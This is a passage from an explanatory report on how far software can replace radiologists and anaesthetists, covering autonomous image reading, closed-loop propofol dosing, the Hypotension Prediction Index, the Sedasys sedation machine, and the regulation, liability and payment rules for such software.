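A programme could also have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images. Retinal Physician describes an English evaluation of eye screening software that used this safeguard, with people reviewing 10% of the negative results. At the typical breast screening site, a 10% sample would find one missed cancer about every three years, which is enough to expose a gross failure but not a modest decline.

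Sites can return to human reading only if they still have people to do it. At one site, this would add a little over an hour of reading a day. If a faulty update affected every site using Vara, which handles more than 250,000 screenings a month, radiologists would have to spend about 3,000 extra hours a month reading scans.

### Conditions for letting software work alone

These cases suggest six conditions:

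1. The task is one narrow question. Every extra finding that "normal" has to rule out needs its own evidence.
2. Someone can check the answer later, through a biopsy, a cancer registry or a more detailed examination. Otherwise nobody can count the misses.
3. The software can hand back cases it is unsure about or can't process, and there is someone to take them.
4. The cost of an error is tolerable compared with what would happen without the software, which may be an expert reading or no examination at all.
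5. A miss has a later chance of being caught before it does serious harm, for example at the next screening round.
6. The hospital monitors the software continuously and can switch it off.

The table applies them to six tasks. The number of missed cases comes from the studies above and in earlier sections, and is only a rough guide because the studies define a miss differently.

| Task | Missed cases per 10,000 cleared | Next chance to catch a miss | Can software work alone? |
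|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye screening | About 420 | Next yearly test | Yes, especially where people now go untested |
| Screening mammograms, clearest cases | About 2, before interval cancers | Next screening round | Probably, in a monitored trial |
| Lung cancer screening CT | Unknown, possibly up to 60 | Next screening round | Not yet proven |
| Hospital chest X-rays | About 770, mostly not critical | Often none | No, except perhaps for healthy people |
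| CT for a lung clot | About 300 | None | No |
| CT of the whole abdomen | No single figure | Often none | No |

Software can report diabetic eye screening without a radiologist, but not CT for lung clots, even though the miss rates are similar. A patient with early eye disease can usually wait a year for the next test, whereas an untreated lung clot can kill within days. The miss rate for clots comes from the American hospital study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, in which radiologists disagreed with about 3% of the software's negative results. Some of those disagreements may have been the radiologists' mistakes, and a lower threshold for flagging scans would reduce the number. Even so, the software would have to improve more than a hundredfold to match Vara's figure.

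Lung cancer screening meets most of the conditions, because the patients have no symptoms and come back for further scans, but there is too little data. The software in the Stockholm pilot cleared only about 500 scans. Even if it missed no dangerous cancer, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 60 per 10,000 cleared scans (three divided by 500).

Software that beats one human reader is not necessarily good enough to report chest X-rays alone. In the Japanese study *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, three programs detected 62.5% to 77.3% of the abnormalities, compared with 59.3% for the human first readers. The best program still missed more than a fifth of the abnormalities. A second person was there to catch some of them, but software working alone would not have that backup.

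CT of the whole abdomen meets almost none of the conditions for reporting without a radiologist. The radiologist has to rule out well over a hundred diseases, many of which have no routine test to confirm the answer, and the patients often need treatment that day.

Even if software is allowed to clear screening mammograms on its own, it shouldn't clear those of women with a lump. These women are far more likely to have cancer, and a wrong "normal" result could persuade a woman to ignore a symptom that would otherwise have led to a diagnosis.

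## Automatic drug delivery and monitoring in anaesthesia

Unlike software that reports a scan, software that keeps a patient anaesthetised makes hundreds of small decisions during an operation, and someone has to catch a bad one within minutes. Researchers have been testing machines that do this for more than twenty years. The machines usually keep patients closer to the target level of anaesthesia than anaesthetists do, but they are still rare outside trials.

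### How a closed loop sets the dose

A closed-loop system for keeping a patient unconscious consists of a sensor, a computer and a pump. It repeats the same cycle throughout the operation:

1. Electrodes on the forehead pick up brain waves, and a monitor converts them into a BIS reading. CLADS, a system that ICU Management & Practice (2016) describes, took a reading every five seconds.
2. The computer subtracts the target, often 50, from the reading. The difference is the error.
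3. A control rule turns the error into a new infusion rate for propofol.
4. The computer checks the new rate against fixed limits, such as a maximum rate and a maximum single change.
5. The pump delivers the new rate.
6. If the signal fails or a reading leaves the safe range, an alarm sounds and the anaesthetist takes over.

The simplest control rules come from industry. They set the infusion rate from the size of the error, its history and its trend, as *Pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic relationship of anesthetic drugs* explains. Here is a simplified rule of this kind, which the computer applies once a minute:

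change in rate = (BIS − 50) + 2 × (BIS now − BIS one minute ago)

Suppose the propofol infusion rate is measured in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute and can change by at most 30 at a time. The patient is steady at a BIS of 50 on a rate of 100 when the surgeon makes the incision.

| Minute | BIS | Change the rule asks for | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 62 | +36, cut to +30 by the limit | 130 |
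| 2 | 64 | +18 | 148 |
| 3 | 57 | −7 | 141 |
| 4 | 50 | −14 | 127 |
| 5 | 46 | −12 | 115 |
| 6 | 48 | +2 | 117 |

At minute 3 the patient is still too lightly anaesthetised, but the rule lowers the dose because the BIS is falling quickly and the propofol from the first two minutes is still taking effect. A rule that used only the latest reading would have raised the dose again and overshot the target by more.

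Suppose that at minute 7 the surgeon's electric cutting tool interferes with the electrodes and the monitor shows 85. The rule would give an increase of 109. The limit would cut this to 30, but the patient would still get more propofol for no reason. A safe system must therefore recognise a bad signal, hold the last rate and alert the anaesthetist if the signal does not return.

Controllers that follow simple rules can also swing above and below the target and react late to sudden changes. More complex controllers add a mathematical model of how propofol spreads through the body and acts on the brain. According to the review *Robotic Anesthesia*, CLADS allows for the time since the infusion began, the delay from averaging the BIS, and the delay before a new dose has its full effect.

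### Two systems that look similar

In target-controlled infusion, the anaesthetist chooses a concentration of the drug in the blood or brain, and the pump calculates the rate needed to reach it from the patient's weight, height, age and sex and a model of how the body handles the drug. The rate starts high and falls as the tissues fill with the drug. By 2018, anaesthetists were using this technique for millions of patients a year, though not in the United States, according to *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* (Mahmoud and Mason, 2018).

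The pump in such a system gets no feedback from the patient. Two patients with the same predicted concentration may have BIS readings of 40 and 65, and the anaesthetist has to notice this and change the target. A closed-loop system can do this automatically. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, randomly assigned 180 patients to have either the machine or the anaesthetist adjust the target, and the machine did better.

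An advice-only system does the reverse. It reads the patient's monitors and recommends a dose, but the anaesthetist decides whether to give it.

| System | Who chooses the goal | Does the machine use readings from the patient? | Who changes the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-controlled infusion | Anaesthetist, as a drug concentration | No | Machine |
| Advice-only | Developers, as normal ranges | Yes | Anaesthetist |
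| Closed loop | Anaesthetist, as a BIS target | Yes | Machine |

*Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management* (2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, tested an advice-only system called ZW-AA-001 on the records of 1,008 patients at six Chinese hospitals. The researchers compared the drug changes the system would have recommended with those the anaesthetists had made, and counted a match if both fell within the same five-minute window. At least one of the researchers works for the system's maker.

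Overall, the system's decisions matched the anaesthetists' 73.3% of the time, but most of the decisions concerned propofol. For the drugs that control heart rate and blood pressure, agreement was 26.3%. The system would have given urapidil, which lowers blood pressure, 1,509 times, whereas the anaesthetists gave it 460 times. For propofol, the system and the anaesthetists agreed 91.1% of the time that the dose needed changing, but only 68.6% of the time on whether to raise or lower it. In the other 1,717 cases, their dose changes went in opposite directions.

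Nobody reviewed these disagreements, so either side may have been right. The system applied fixed thresholds, while the anaesthetists may have tolerated a high reading because they could see that the surgeon was about to finish. The study design also can't show how patients would have fared if the anaesthetists had followed the system's advice, because every later reading in the records reflects the dose the anaesthetist chose.

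### What closed loops achieve

The best summary of the evidence is a meta-analysis in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* of 17 trials with 1,898 patients, which compared closed-loop systems guided by BIS with anaesthetists adjusting the dose by hand. Eichhorn (2026), in *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"*, reports that the closed-loop systems increased the time patients spent within 10 points of the target by 17.6%. Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* puts this at about 20 extra minutes in a two-hour operation.

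Almost all of the gain came from avoiding anaesthesia that was too deep. Time with a BIS below 40 fell by 17.2%, and time above 60 did not change. Patients' breathing tubes came out 1.7 minutes sooner on average. Patients received the same total amount of propofol and the same amount of drugs that raise blood pressure, so the machines seem to have timed the propofol better.

The machines probably do better partly because they adjust the dose far more often. In the six Chinese hospitals, anaesthetists changed the propofol rate about six times per operation, and the median operation lasted 74 minutes. A closed loop can make that many changes in a minute. Another likely reason is that anaesthetists have good reason to err towards deeper anaesthesia, since waking during surgery is a disaster for the patient, while being slightly too deep usually causes no obvious harm.

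Machines can also manage more than one drug. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* reports a trial of a system that gives an anaesthetic, a painkiller and a muscle relaxant. The effects of all three drugs were adequate for 87% of the operation when the system gave them and 65% when they were given by hand. The researchers built the system and defined "adequate" themselves, so an independent trial might find a smaller gap.

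### Deaths, awareness and delirium

Time in the BIS range is a weak guide to whether patients do better. The controller aims for a target BIS and researchers then use the BIS to evaluate it, so if the BIS is a poor measure of a patient's consciousness, the controller can score perfectly while the patient is awake. The 1.7 minutes saved at the end of each operation matter little by themselves, since a theatre doing four operations a day would gain about seven minutes.

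Awareness during surgery is too rare for these trials to measure. If one patient in 1,000 is aware, the 17 trials together would contain about two cases. A trial able to show that closed loops halve the rate would need about 47,000 patients in each group, roughly 50 times as many in total as the meta-analysis had.

The nearest evidence on deaths comes from trials that varied the depth of anaesthesia without automating it. Short and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2019) studied 6,644 older patients whose anaesthetists aimed for a BIS of either 50 or 35. After a year, 6.5% of the lighter group and 7.2% of the deeper group had died, a difference that could be due to chance. If such a large change in target makes no clear difference to survival, holding the target more precisely is unlikely to have a large effect.

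The evidence on delirium, a state of confusion common in older patients after surgery, is mixed. In a substudy of about 500 patients from the same trial, delirium affected 19% of the lighter group and 28% of the deeper group. But in a 2019 trial in *JAMA* by Wildes and colleagues, in which anaesthetists used brain-wave monitoring to avoid overly deep anaesthesia, delirium affected 26% of the monitored patients and 23% of the others.

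In one closed-loop trial, cognitive scores a week after surgery were unchanged in the closed-loop group but had fallen by a median of one point in the other group (P = 0.033), according to GlobalRPH, a reference site for pharmacists. This is a small difference at a single time point, and researchers need to repeat the trial with more patients and a longer follow-up. Closed loops probably don't harm patients and may help older ones a little, but no trial has shown that they save lives or prevent awareness during surgery.

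### Predicting low blood pressure

Low blood pressure during surgery is associated with kidney damage, heart damage and death afterwards, so a few minutes' warning could be valuable. The best-known product for this is the Hypotension Prediction Index, from the American company Edwards Lifesciences. It analyses the shape of the pressure wave in an artery and scores the risk that average pressure will soon drop below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. In most trials, staff look for a cause and treat it when the score passes 80 or 85.

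The review *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* cites an early study by the index's developers, in which the index predicted low blood pressure 15 minutes ahead with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 87%. But the developers counted a period as low pressure if the average pressure was below 65 mmHg and as normal only if it was above 75 mmHg, and they left out everything in between.

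This makes prediction look easier than it is. All the normal examples had a pressure above 75, so any example at 70 must have come from the minutes before a fall. A model trained on such data can score well by learning that a pressure below 75 means a fall is coming. In a real operation, many patients stay at 70 for an hour and are fine.

*AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* calls this data leakage, meaning that the developers used the outcome to choose the training examples. It cites a study of 100 patients in which the index and the current pressure had a rank correlation of 0.99, so a lower pressure almost always went with a higher index. An ordinary monitor with its alarm set a few mmHg above 65 could give much the same warning.

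Trials of whether the index prevents low pressure have had mixed results. *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension* randomised 60 patients and found far less low pressure with the index. However, staff in the index group could treat early, while staff in the control group waited until the pressure fell below 65. The trial therefore shows that early treatment prevents low pressure, and a simple alarm at 72 might have worked equally well. In *Acumen hypotension prediction index guidance for prevention and treatment of hypotension*, patients averaged 9 minutes of low pressure with the index, compared with 25 minutes in past patients, which is a weak comparison. A pilot trial by Maheshwari and colleagues with 214 patients found no reduction. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* gives the likely reasons: the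 warnings came late, the treatment rules were complicated and some anaesthetists ignored the alerts.

The largest of these trials, *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025), measured harm to patients. It randomised 917 patients at 28 hospitals that all had previous experience with the index.

| Within 30 days (kidney injury within 7) | Index | Usual care |
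|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Any complication | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Deaths | 5 of 459 | 4 of 458 |

The differences could all be due to chance. The uncertainty is wide, though, and for kidney injury it runs from a 46% reduction to a 49% increase. The researchers did not record blood pressure during the operations or whether staff followed the index, so the trial can't show whether the index failed to prevent low blood pressure or prevented it without improving outcomes.

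Other evidence suggests that preventing low blood pressure may not help much. Two trials published in *JAMA* in October 2025 tested better blood pressure management without the index. IMPROVE-multi gave each patient an individual pressure target, and PRETREAT had anaesthetists treat low pressure before it happened. Neither reduced complications. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) quotes specialists who want research to move on to "the true drivers of perioperative risk". Low pressure may often be a sign that a patient is frail or bleeding, and raising the pressure does not treat either problem.

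Pumps that automatically adjust vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure, have a similar record. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* pooled trials of these pumps. They kept blood pressure in range for longer than staff did, with no clear difference in adverse events or time in intensive care.

### Sedasys

Sedasys went further than any of these systems, because hospitals bought it to sedate patients without an anaesthetist in the room. Ethicon, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, built it to give propofol during colonoscopy and upper endoscopy, a camera examination of the stomach. Under American labelling, only people trained in general anaesthesia may give propofol, because a slightly excessive dose can stop a patient's breathing. A nurse can give the usual alternative, midazolam with an opioid, but it wears off more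 slowly.

The machine could give only minimal to moderate sedation, in which the patient still responds, and only to fairly healthy adults. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how it worked:

1. The clinician entered a dose rate of at most 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The machine gave a loading dose over three minutes and then continued at that rate.
2. It monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also asked the patient, by voice and vibration, to squeeze a handset.
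3. If the patient responded slowly, it restricted increases in the dose.
4. If oxygen in the blood fell to 92%, it paused the propofol and then restarted at a lower rate. If the patient stopped breathing or oxygen fell further, it stopped the drug until the clinician restarted it.

Mahmoud and Mason call this a closed loop. Lin, La Selva and colleagues (2017), in *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy*, disagree, because the machine could lower the dose by itself but never raise it. Lin's description is more accurate, because the clinician controlled the pump and the automation served only as a safeguard.

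The main trial randomised 1,000 patients to Sedasys or to midazolam with an opioid. In both groups a nurse without training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction.

| | Sedasys | Midazolam and opioid |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy patients whose oxygen fell below 90% | 5% | 15% |
| Average recovery time after colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Doctors' satisfaction with colonoscopy sedation, out of 100 | 92 | 76 |
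| All patients sedated more deeply than intended | 12 of 496 | 5 of 504 |

Two of the eight centres had much worse oxygen results than the others in both groups, but Sedasys still did better in colonoscopy when the FDA excluded them. In upper endoscopy the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. Johnson & Johnson's press release, *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013), advertised reduced "risks associated with oversedation". That is a fair description of the oxygen results but seems inconsistent with the last row of the table, although 12 cases against 5 could just about be chance. The trial also did not compare Sedasys with an anaesthetist giving propofol, the comparison that matters most for judging whether it could displace anaesthetists.

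An advisory panel voted 8 to 2 for conditional approval of Sedasys in 2009, but the FDA rejected the device the next year, as AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reports. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had objected that there was too little safety data and that the machine could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*. The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013. The main conditions were that users had special training, one team member did nothing but manage the sedation, and an anaesthesia professional was on site for emergencies.

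Ethicon could have had the third condition lifted by completing two further studies. One was to enrol 7,430 patients to show that an anaesthesia professional had to step in for no more than one patient in 1,000. Two such interventions would have kept the condition in place.

The largest report from ordinary practice suggests how hard that standard was. At Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle, Lin and colleagues used Sedasys for 2,677 colonoscopies in a year. Two patients needed brief ventilation with a mask, and the team called an anaesthesiologist for one of them, who recovered before the anaesthesiologist had to act. With no rescues in 2,677 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.1 in 1,000. Patients spent 31 minutes in recovery, against 45.6 minutes for similar patients who had midazolam the year before, a difference that would have freed about 650 hours of recovery-room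 time. Five of the researchers had consulted for Sedasys, and the comparison was with past patients, but a gap of almost 15 minutes is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the machine in March 2016. There are several accounts of why:

- The company told Gapinski, in *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, that it wanted to concentrate on products with more growth. It had announced 3,000 job cuts in its device business shortly before.
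- National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* blames a lack of demand, which it traces to the anaesthesiologists' opposition, the short list of permitted procedures and the rule that only a clinician could raise the dose.
- Mahmoud and Mason blame the product. The dose could only go down automatically, the dosing schedule was too slow for busy endoscopy units, and moderate sedation satisfied neither patients nor doctors.
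- Gizmodo's *Robot Anesthesiologists Lose Their Jobs Because of Humans* reports poor sales, with four hospitals using the machine by mid-2015, even though it cost a tenth as much per procedure as an anaesthesiologist. Popular Science's *Anesthesiology robot gets put to sleep* puts the costs at about $200 and up to $2,000.

The company explained why it dropped Sedasys, which was selling slowly, but not why sales were slow. A recall in May 2015 probably hurt sales. The FDA classified it as Class I, its most serious category, according to PlainRecalls' *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2015).

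The approval conditions probably hurt sales the most, because they left few hospitals with a reason to buy the system. A unit where nurses already gave midazolam could shorten recoveries, but it needed an anaesthesia professional in the building. A unit that used anaesthesiologists could save their fees, but it had to accept lighter sedation, and Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014) had warned in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation* that endoscopy often needs deep sedation. The loading dose was also slow, taking three minutes when the average procedure in the early studies took under seven.

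The anaesthesiologists' lobbying may have made the FDA's conditions stricter, but the agency had its own evidence for them. The machine had sedated more patients too deeply, and nobody had shown that a short course could teach a nurse to rescue them.

### The job from assessment to emergence

Automation is furthest along in the middle of an anaesthetic and has barely reached the two ends.

| Part of the job | State of automation |
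|---|---|
| Assessing the patient and agreeing a plan | Software estimates risk and predicts a difficult airway; a person examines, decides and talks to the patient |
| Making the patient unconscious | Closed loops have done it in trials |
| Inserting the breathing tube | Robot prototypes under a doctor's control; cameras with software that guides the doctor |
| Numbing a nerve for surgery | Robot prototypes; software that labels nerves on ultrasound |
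| Keeping the patient unconscious | Working automation for anaesthetic gas; trial systems for propofol |
| Pain relief and muscle relaxation | Trial systems |
| Blood pressure | Warning software on sale; closed-loop pumps in trials |
| Waking the patient and removing the tube | A closed loop can stop the drugs on time; a person judges whether the patient can breathe |
| Bleeding, allergic reactions, blocked airways | Alarms only |

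The gas systems are the most practical example. The anaesthetist sets a target concentration of anaesthetic gas in the patient's exhaled breath, and the anaesthesia machine adjusts the supply to maintain it. *Closed loop control of end tidal anesthetic concentration*, a blog post, reports that staff who used this in a trial published in 2024 liked it, and argues that automating routine steps leaves people more attention for unusual problems. The machine directly measures the gas it controls, so it avoids the uncertainty about what BIS means. It also replaces only a few manual dial adjustments.

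Putting in a breathing tube is much harder to automate. Throats differ from patient to patient, blood or vomit may block the view, and the patient isn't breathing in the meantime. Thomas Hemmerling's team at McGill University in Montreal used a robotic arm to intubate a small group of patients in 2012 and tested robot-assisted nerve blocks soon afterwards. In both cases a doctor operated the robot, so it steadied and extended the doctor's hand but saved no one's time.

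Pain relief poses a different problem because there is no agreed measure for a controller to target. *Pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic relationship of anesthetic drugs* points out that researchers still dispute whether any monitor can measure pain in an unconscious patient. A system can infer pain from a rising heart rate or BIS, but blood loss can also raise the heart rate, and a painkiller would then make the patient's condition worse.

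### Why rare emergencies set the staffing

A machine that adjusted drugs well would not replace most anaesthetists, because hospitals also need them for emergencies. The number a hospital needs depends on how fast help has to arrive. A blocked airway, for example, leaves too little time to call someone from another building.

Suppose one two-hour anaesthetic in 200 has an emergency that needs a specialist's full attention for 20 minutes, and each theatre does four operations a day. The figures are invented, but they show how the risk grows:

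| Theatres per specialist | An emergency happens | Two overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Every 12 to 13 working days | About once in 20 years |
| 12 | Every 4 working days | About once in 2 years |

Tripling the number of theatres makes overlapping emergencies eleven times as common, because an emergency in each extra theatre can coincide with one in any other. Emergencies would overlap more often in real hospitals, since they cluster at the start and end of anaesthetics and most theatres start work at the same hour. A closed loop that managed propofol perfectly would change these figures only if it prevented emergencies. It may prevent some caused by overdosing, but it can't prevent a torn artery or an allergic reaction to an antibiotic.

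Some emergencies are also hard to recognise. In The American Interest's *Will a Computer Replace Your Doctor?*, an anaesthesiologist describes a patient with a full stomach who lost consciousness under a spinal anaesthetic, which should numb only the lower body. If she was merely asleep, the doctor should leave her alone. If the drug had spread towards her brain, she might have lost her cough reflex and needed a breathing tube to keep food out of her lungs. Her airway was a difficult one, so trying to insert the tube could make her vomit. The doctor had to weigh these risks within moments, and a controller that targets a BIS of 50 cannot represent that choice.

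Automation could still allow someone with less training to take the nurse anaesthetist's place beside the patient. Sedasys was an attempt to do this for the mildest kind of anaesthetic care, but the FDA required a dedicated person to watch the patient and an anaesthesia professional to be close by. A regulator would be unlikely to require less for general anaesthesia, in which the patient usually can't breathe unaided.

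### The 2016 forecast for anaesthesiology

The Hypotension Prediction Index is the closest match to the monitoring software on which Obermeyer and Emanuel based their forecast for anaesthesia. Hospitals can buy it, but it mostly repeats what the pressure monitor already shows, and the largest trial found no benefit to patients. An anaesthetist still has to decide how to respond to each warning, so the software has added a task without removing any.

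The stronger results are in dosing, and machine learning contributed little to most of them. The controllers use engineering rules, like the one worked through above, or models of how drugs spread through the body. Only some prototypes learn from data. Researchers had already tested closed loops for propofol by 2003, well before the forecast.

Closed-loop systems have also been slow to move from trials into hospitals. In 2015, *Pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic relationship of anesthetic drugs* described all such systems for anaesthesia as prototypes that were not approved in Europe or the United States. *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, based on a search for trials up to November 2022, still called the technology a research tool with an uncertain balance of risk and benefit.

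A 2014 article, also called *Robotic Anesthesia*, argues that only regulation keeps fully automated anaesthesia out of hospitals, not performance or safety. It is right about performance on the BIS. But the harms that matter may affect one patient in thousands, so 1,898 patients are far too few to show that a machine is safe, and the regulators' caution is reasonable.

The forecast was roughly right about what machines can do, since a computer can now keep a patient at a set depth of anaesthesia better than a person can, but its prediction of replacement has failed so far. Over the next few years, machines will most likely manage anaesthesia during the steady middle of routine operations while someone qualified stays in the room. This would reduce the number of anaesthesiologists only if hospitals let each one cover more theatres, and hospitals would first need evidence that help still arrives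 in time.

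## Who must sign, who is liable and who pays

Software cannot replace a radiologist on a scan that the law requires a radiologist to read, however accurate the software is. Where the law has no such requirement, hospitals still have to consider who will pay for the reading and who will be liable for a mistake.

### American rules on who reads

The strictest American rule covers mammograms. *Quality standards*, in the federal government's online regulations (eCFR), requires every physician who interprets mammograms to hold a state medical licence and meet set qualifications, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) defines an interpreting physician as a licensed physician. Software can't hold a licence, so a clinic can't make it the only reader. This regulation would have to change before Mitchell Katz's plan to have radiologists look only at flagged images could cover breast screening.

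For other scans, payment rules have a similar effect. Medicare and Medicaid (the public insurer for people on low incomes) pay for a radiology examination only if a licensed physician does the final read, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Similarly, Medicare pays a directing anaesthesiologist only if they take part in induction and emergence in person.

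The FDA decides whether a company may sell the software, and it has different requirements for software that assists a doctor and software that works alone. Mousa explains in Works in Progress that the maker of an assisting or triage tool only has to match tools already on sale. The maker of an autonomous tool must also show that it will reject any scan it can't judge, such as a blurry one or one from an unusual scanner. IDx-DR, the eye software, is only for adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It needs two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and if glare or poor focus spoils them, it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist. The FDA requires more of autonomous tools because, with no doctor looking at the images, a hidden fault could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed.

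FDA permission for an AI system to work alone does not override the mammography regulation or require Medicare to pay. The report-drafting systems now under FDA review fit the existing rules better, because a radiologist would still check and sign each report.

### The European Union's oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, is less strict about who reads images. It classes AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's briefing *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The Act's oversight duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them, interpret their output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop them safely.

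Article 14 doesn't require anyone to look at every result. It requires separate confirmation by two people only when software identifies someone from biometric data, such as a face. Lawmakers wrote no similar rule for medicine, so Article 14 seems to leave room for products such as Vara's, which reports clearly normal mammograms on its own.

Makers must also help users stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this duty for focusing on makers and neglecting the product designs and working conditions that cause the bias. The criticism seems right, because radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment knew the software's predictions well and still combined them badly with their own judgement.

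These duties do not apply to medical software yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which lawmakers adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide by the law firm COBALT, lists medical devices among those products. The whole Act was originally due to apply by August 2027, but the technical standards that companies need were late.

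A model already on sale when the duties begin can stay on sale without meeting them until its maker significantly changes the design. This could discourage improvement, because a company that replaced its AI models as often as Vara has could lose the exemption.

The European Union is also still deciding whether medical software should have to comply with both the AI Act and the law on medical devices. According to the trade body MedTech Europe, the European Parliament wanted to fold the AI duties into device law, but the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping both. As a compromise, the Commission can limit an AI Act duty where device law already gives equal protection, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

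On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform of device law that could go further, aiming to reduce the burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025). It would exempt medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk duties unless the Commission passed a separate act to apply them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The Parliament's health committee has since adopted its position on the reform, according to *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* in the German pharmacy journal Pharmazeutische Zeitung. If the Commission's version becomes law, Article 14 may never apply directly to radiology software.

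### The British rule of two human readers

The NHS Breast Screening Programme requires two human readers for each mammogram. Kelly and colleagues write that replacing one of them with software would need new national guidelines and changes to the programme's computer system. Readers enter a reason in that system whenever they recall a woman, and Google's software doesn't provide one. The EDITH trial may justify changing the rule on the second reader, but not removing both readers.

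### When software reads alone and gets it wrong

If no doctor has read the scan, an injured patient's claim falls on the clinic or the software's maker. Mousa reports that American malpractice insurers are unwilling to cover the clinic in such cases. Their contracts now often cover only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". Diagnostic errors already account for about a third of American malpractice payouts.

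Insurers worry that one software fault could produce many claims at once. Suppose 100 hospitals each rely on a different radiologist, and each radiologist has a 1% chance a year of causing a large claim. The insurer can expect about one claim a year and will rarely see more than four. If all 100 hospitals instead use the same program, and it has a 1% chance a year of a fault that causes a claim at every hospital, the average is still one claim a year. But the claims arrive 100 at a time, about once a century, so the insurer would have to hold far more money in reserve.

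Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, takes on this risk itself. It has product liability insurance and promises to reimburse clinics for damages caused by the software's mistakes if they use it exactly as the FDA label prescribes. A clinic that tested a child, for example, would lose that protection. Such a promise protects clinics only as far as the company can pay, which matters more for a missed cancer than for missed early eye disease.

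### When a radiologist overrules or follows the software

A radiologist who reads a scan can be sued over a missed diagnosis, whatever the software found. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues on how jurors might judge such cases. The participants were 1,334 American adults (2 Minute Medicine, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). They read about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

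| Brain bleed case | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Radiologist had no AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often its "normal" results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

A radiologist who makes a mistake by following the software gets little protection, since the gap between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance. Overruling the software when it was right added almost 20 percentage points. Telling jurors the error rate helped the defence, probably because some people assume that AI doesn't make mistakes.

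A follow-up study gave the same brain bleed case to 282 new participants. In both versions, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly cleared it, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In the first version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the second, the radiologist had also read it beforehand without AI. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient in the first version and 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the second. The second figure is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when the radiologist had no AI, so the extra reading seems to remove most of the added liability risk of overruling the AI. It also takes time, which would use up some or all of the saving that led the hospital to buy the software.

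The participants read a short description, without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Most real malpractice cases also settle before trial. But lawyers base settlements partly on what they expect a jury to decide, so the result is still relevant to hospitals.

Radiologists may stop overruling the software, because they could be sued for dismissing a correct flag but are unlikely to suffer for accepting a false one. A patient with a false flag would then go through an unnecessary test. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that patients undergo needless follow-up as a result and healthcare becomes more expensive for everyone. British arbitrators rejected most of the software's false alarms, but American radiologists who feared a lawsuit might reject far fewer, which would increase recalls.

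### How payment shapes what hospitals buy

Suppose an insurer pays a hospital $40 when a physician reads a scan, the radiologist's time costs $30, and the software costs $5 a scan. These invented figures show how much the payment rule matters.

| Who reads | Payment | Cost | Left for the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | $40 | $30 | $10 |
| Radiologist with software that saves no time | $40 | $35 | $5 |
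| The same, with $7 extra for using software | $47 | $35 | $12 |
| Radiologist with software that saves a third of the time | $40 | $25 | $15 |
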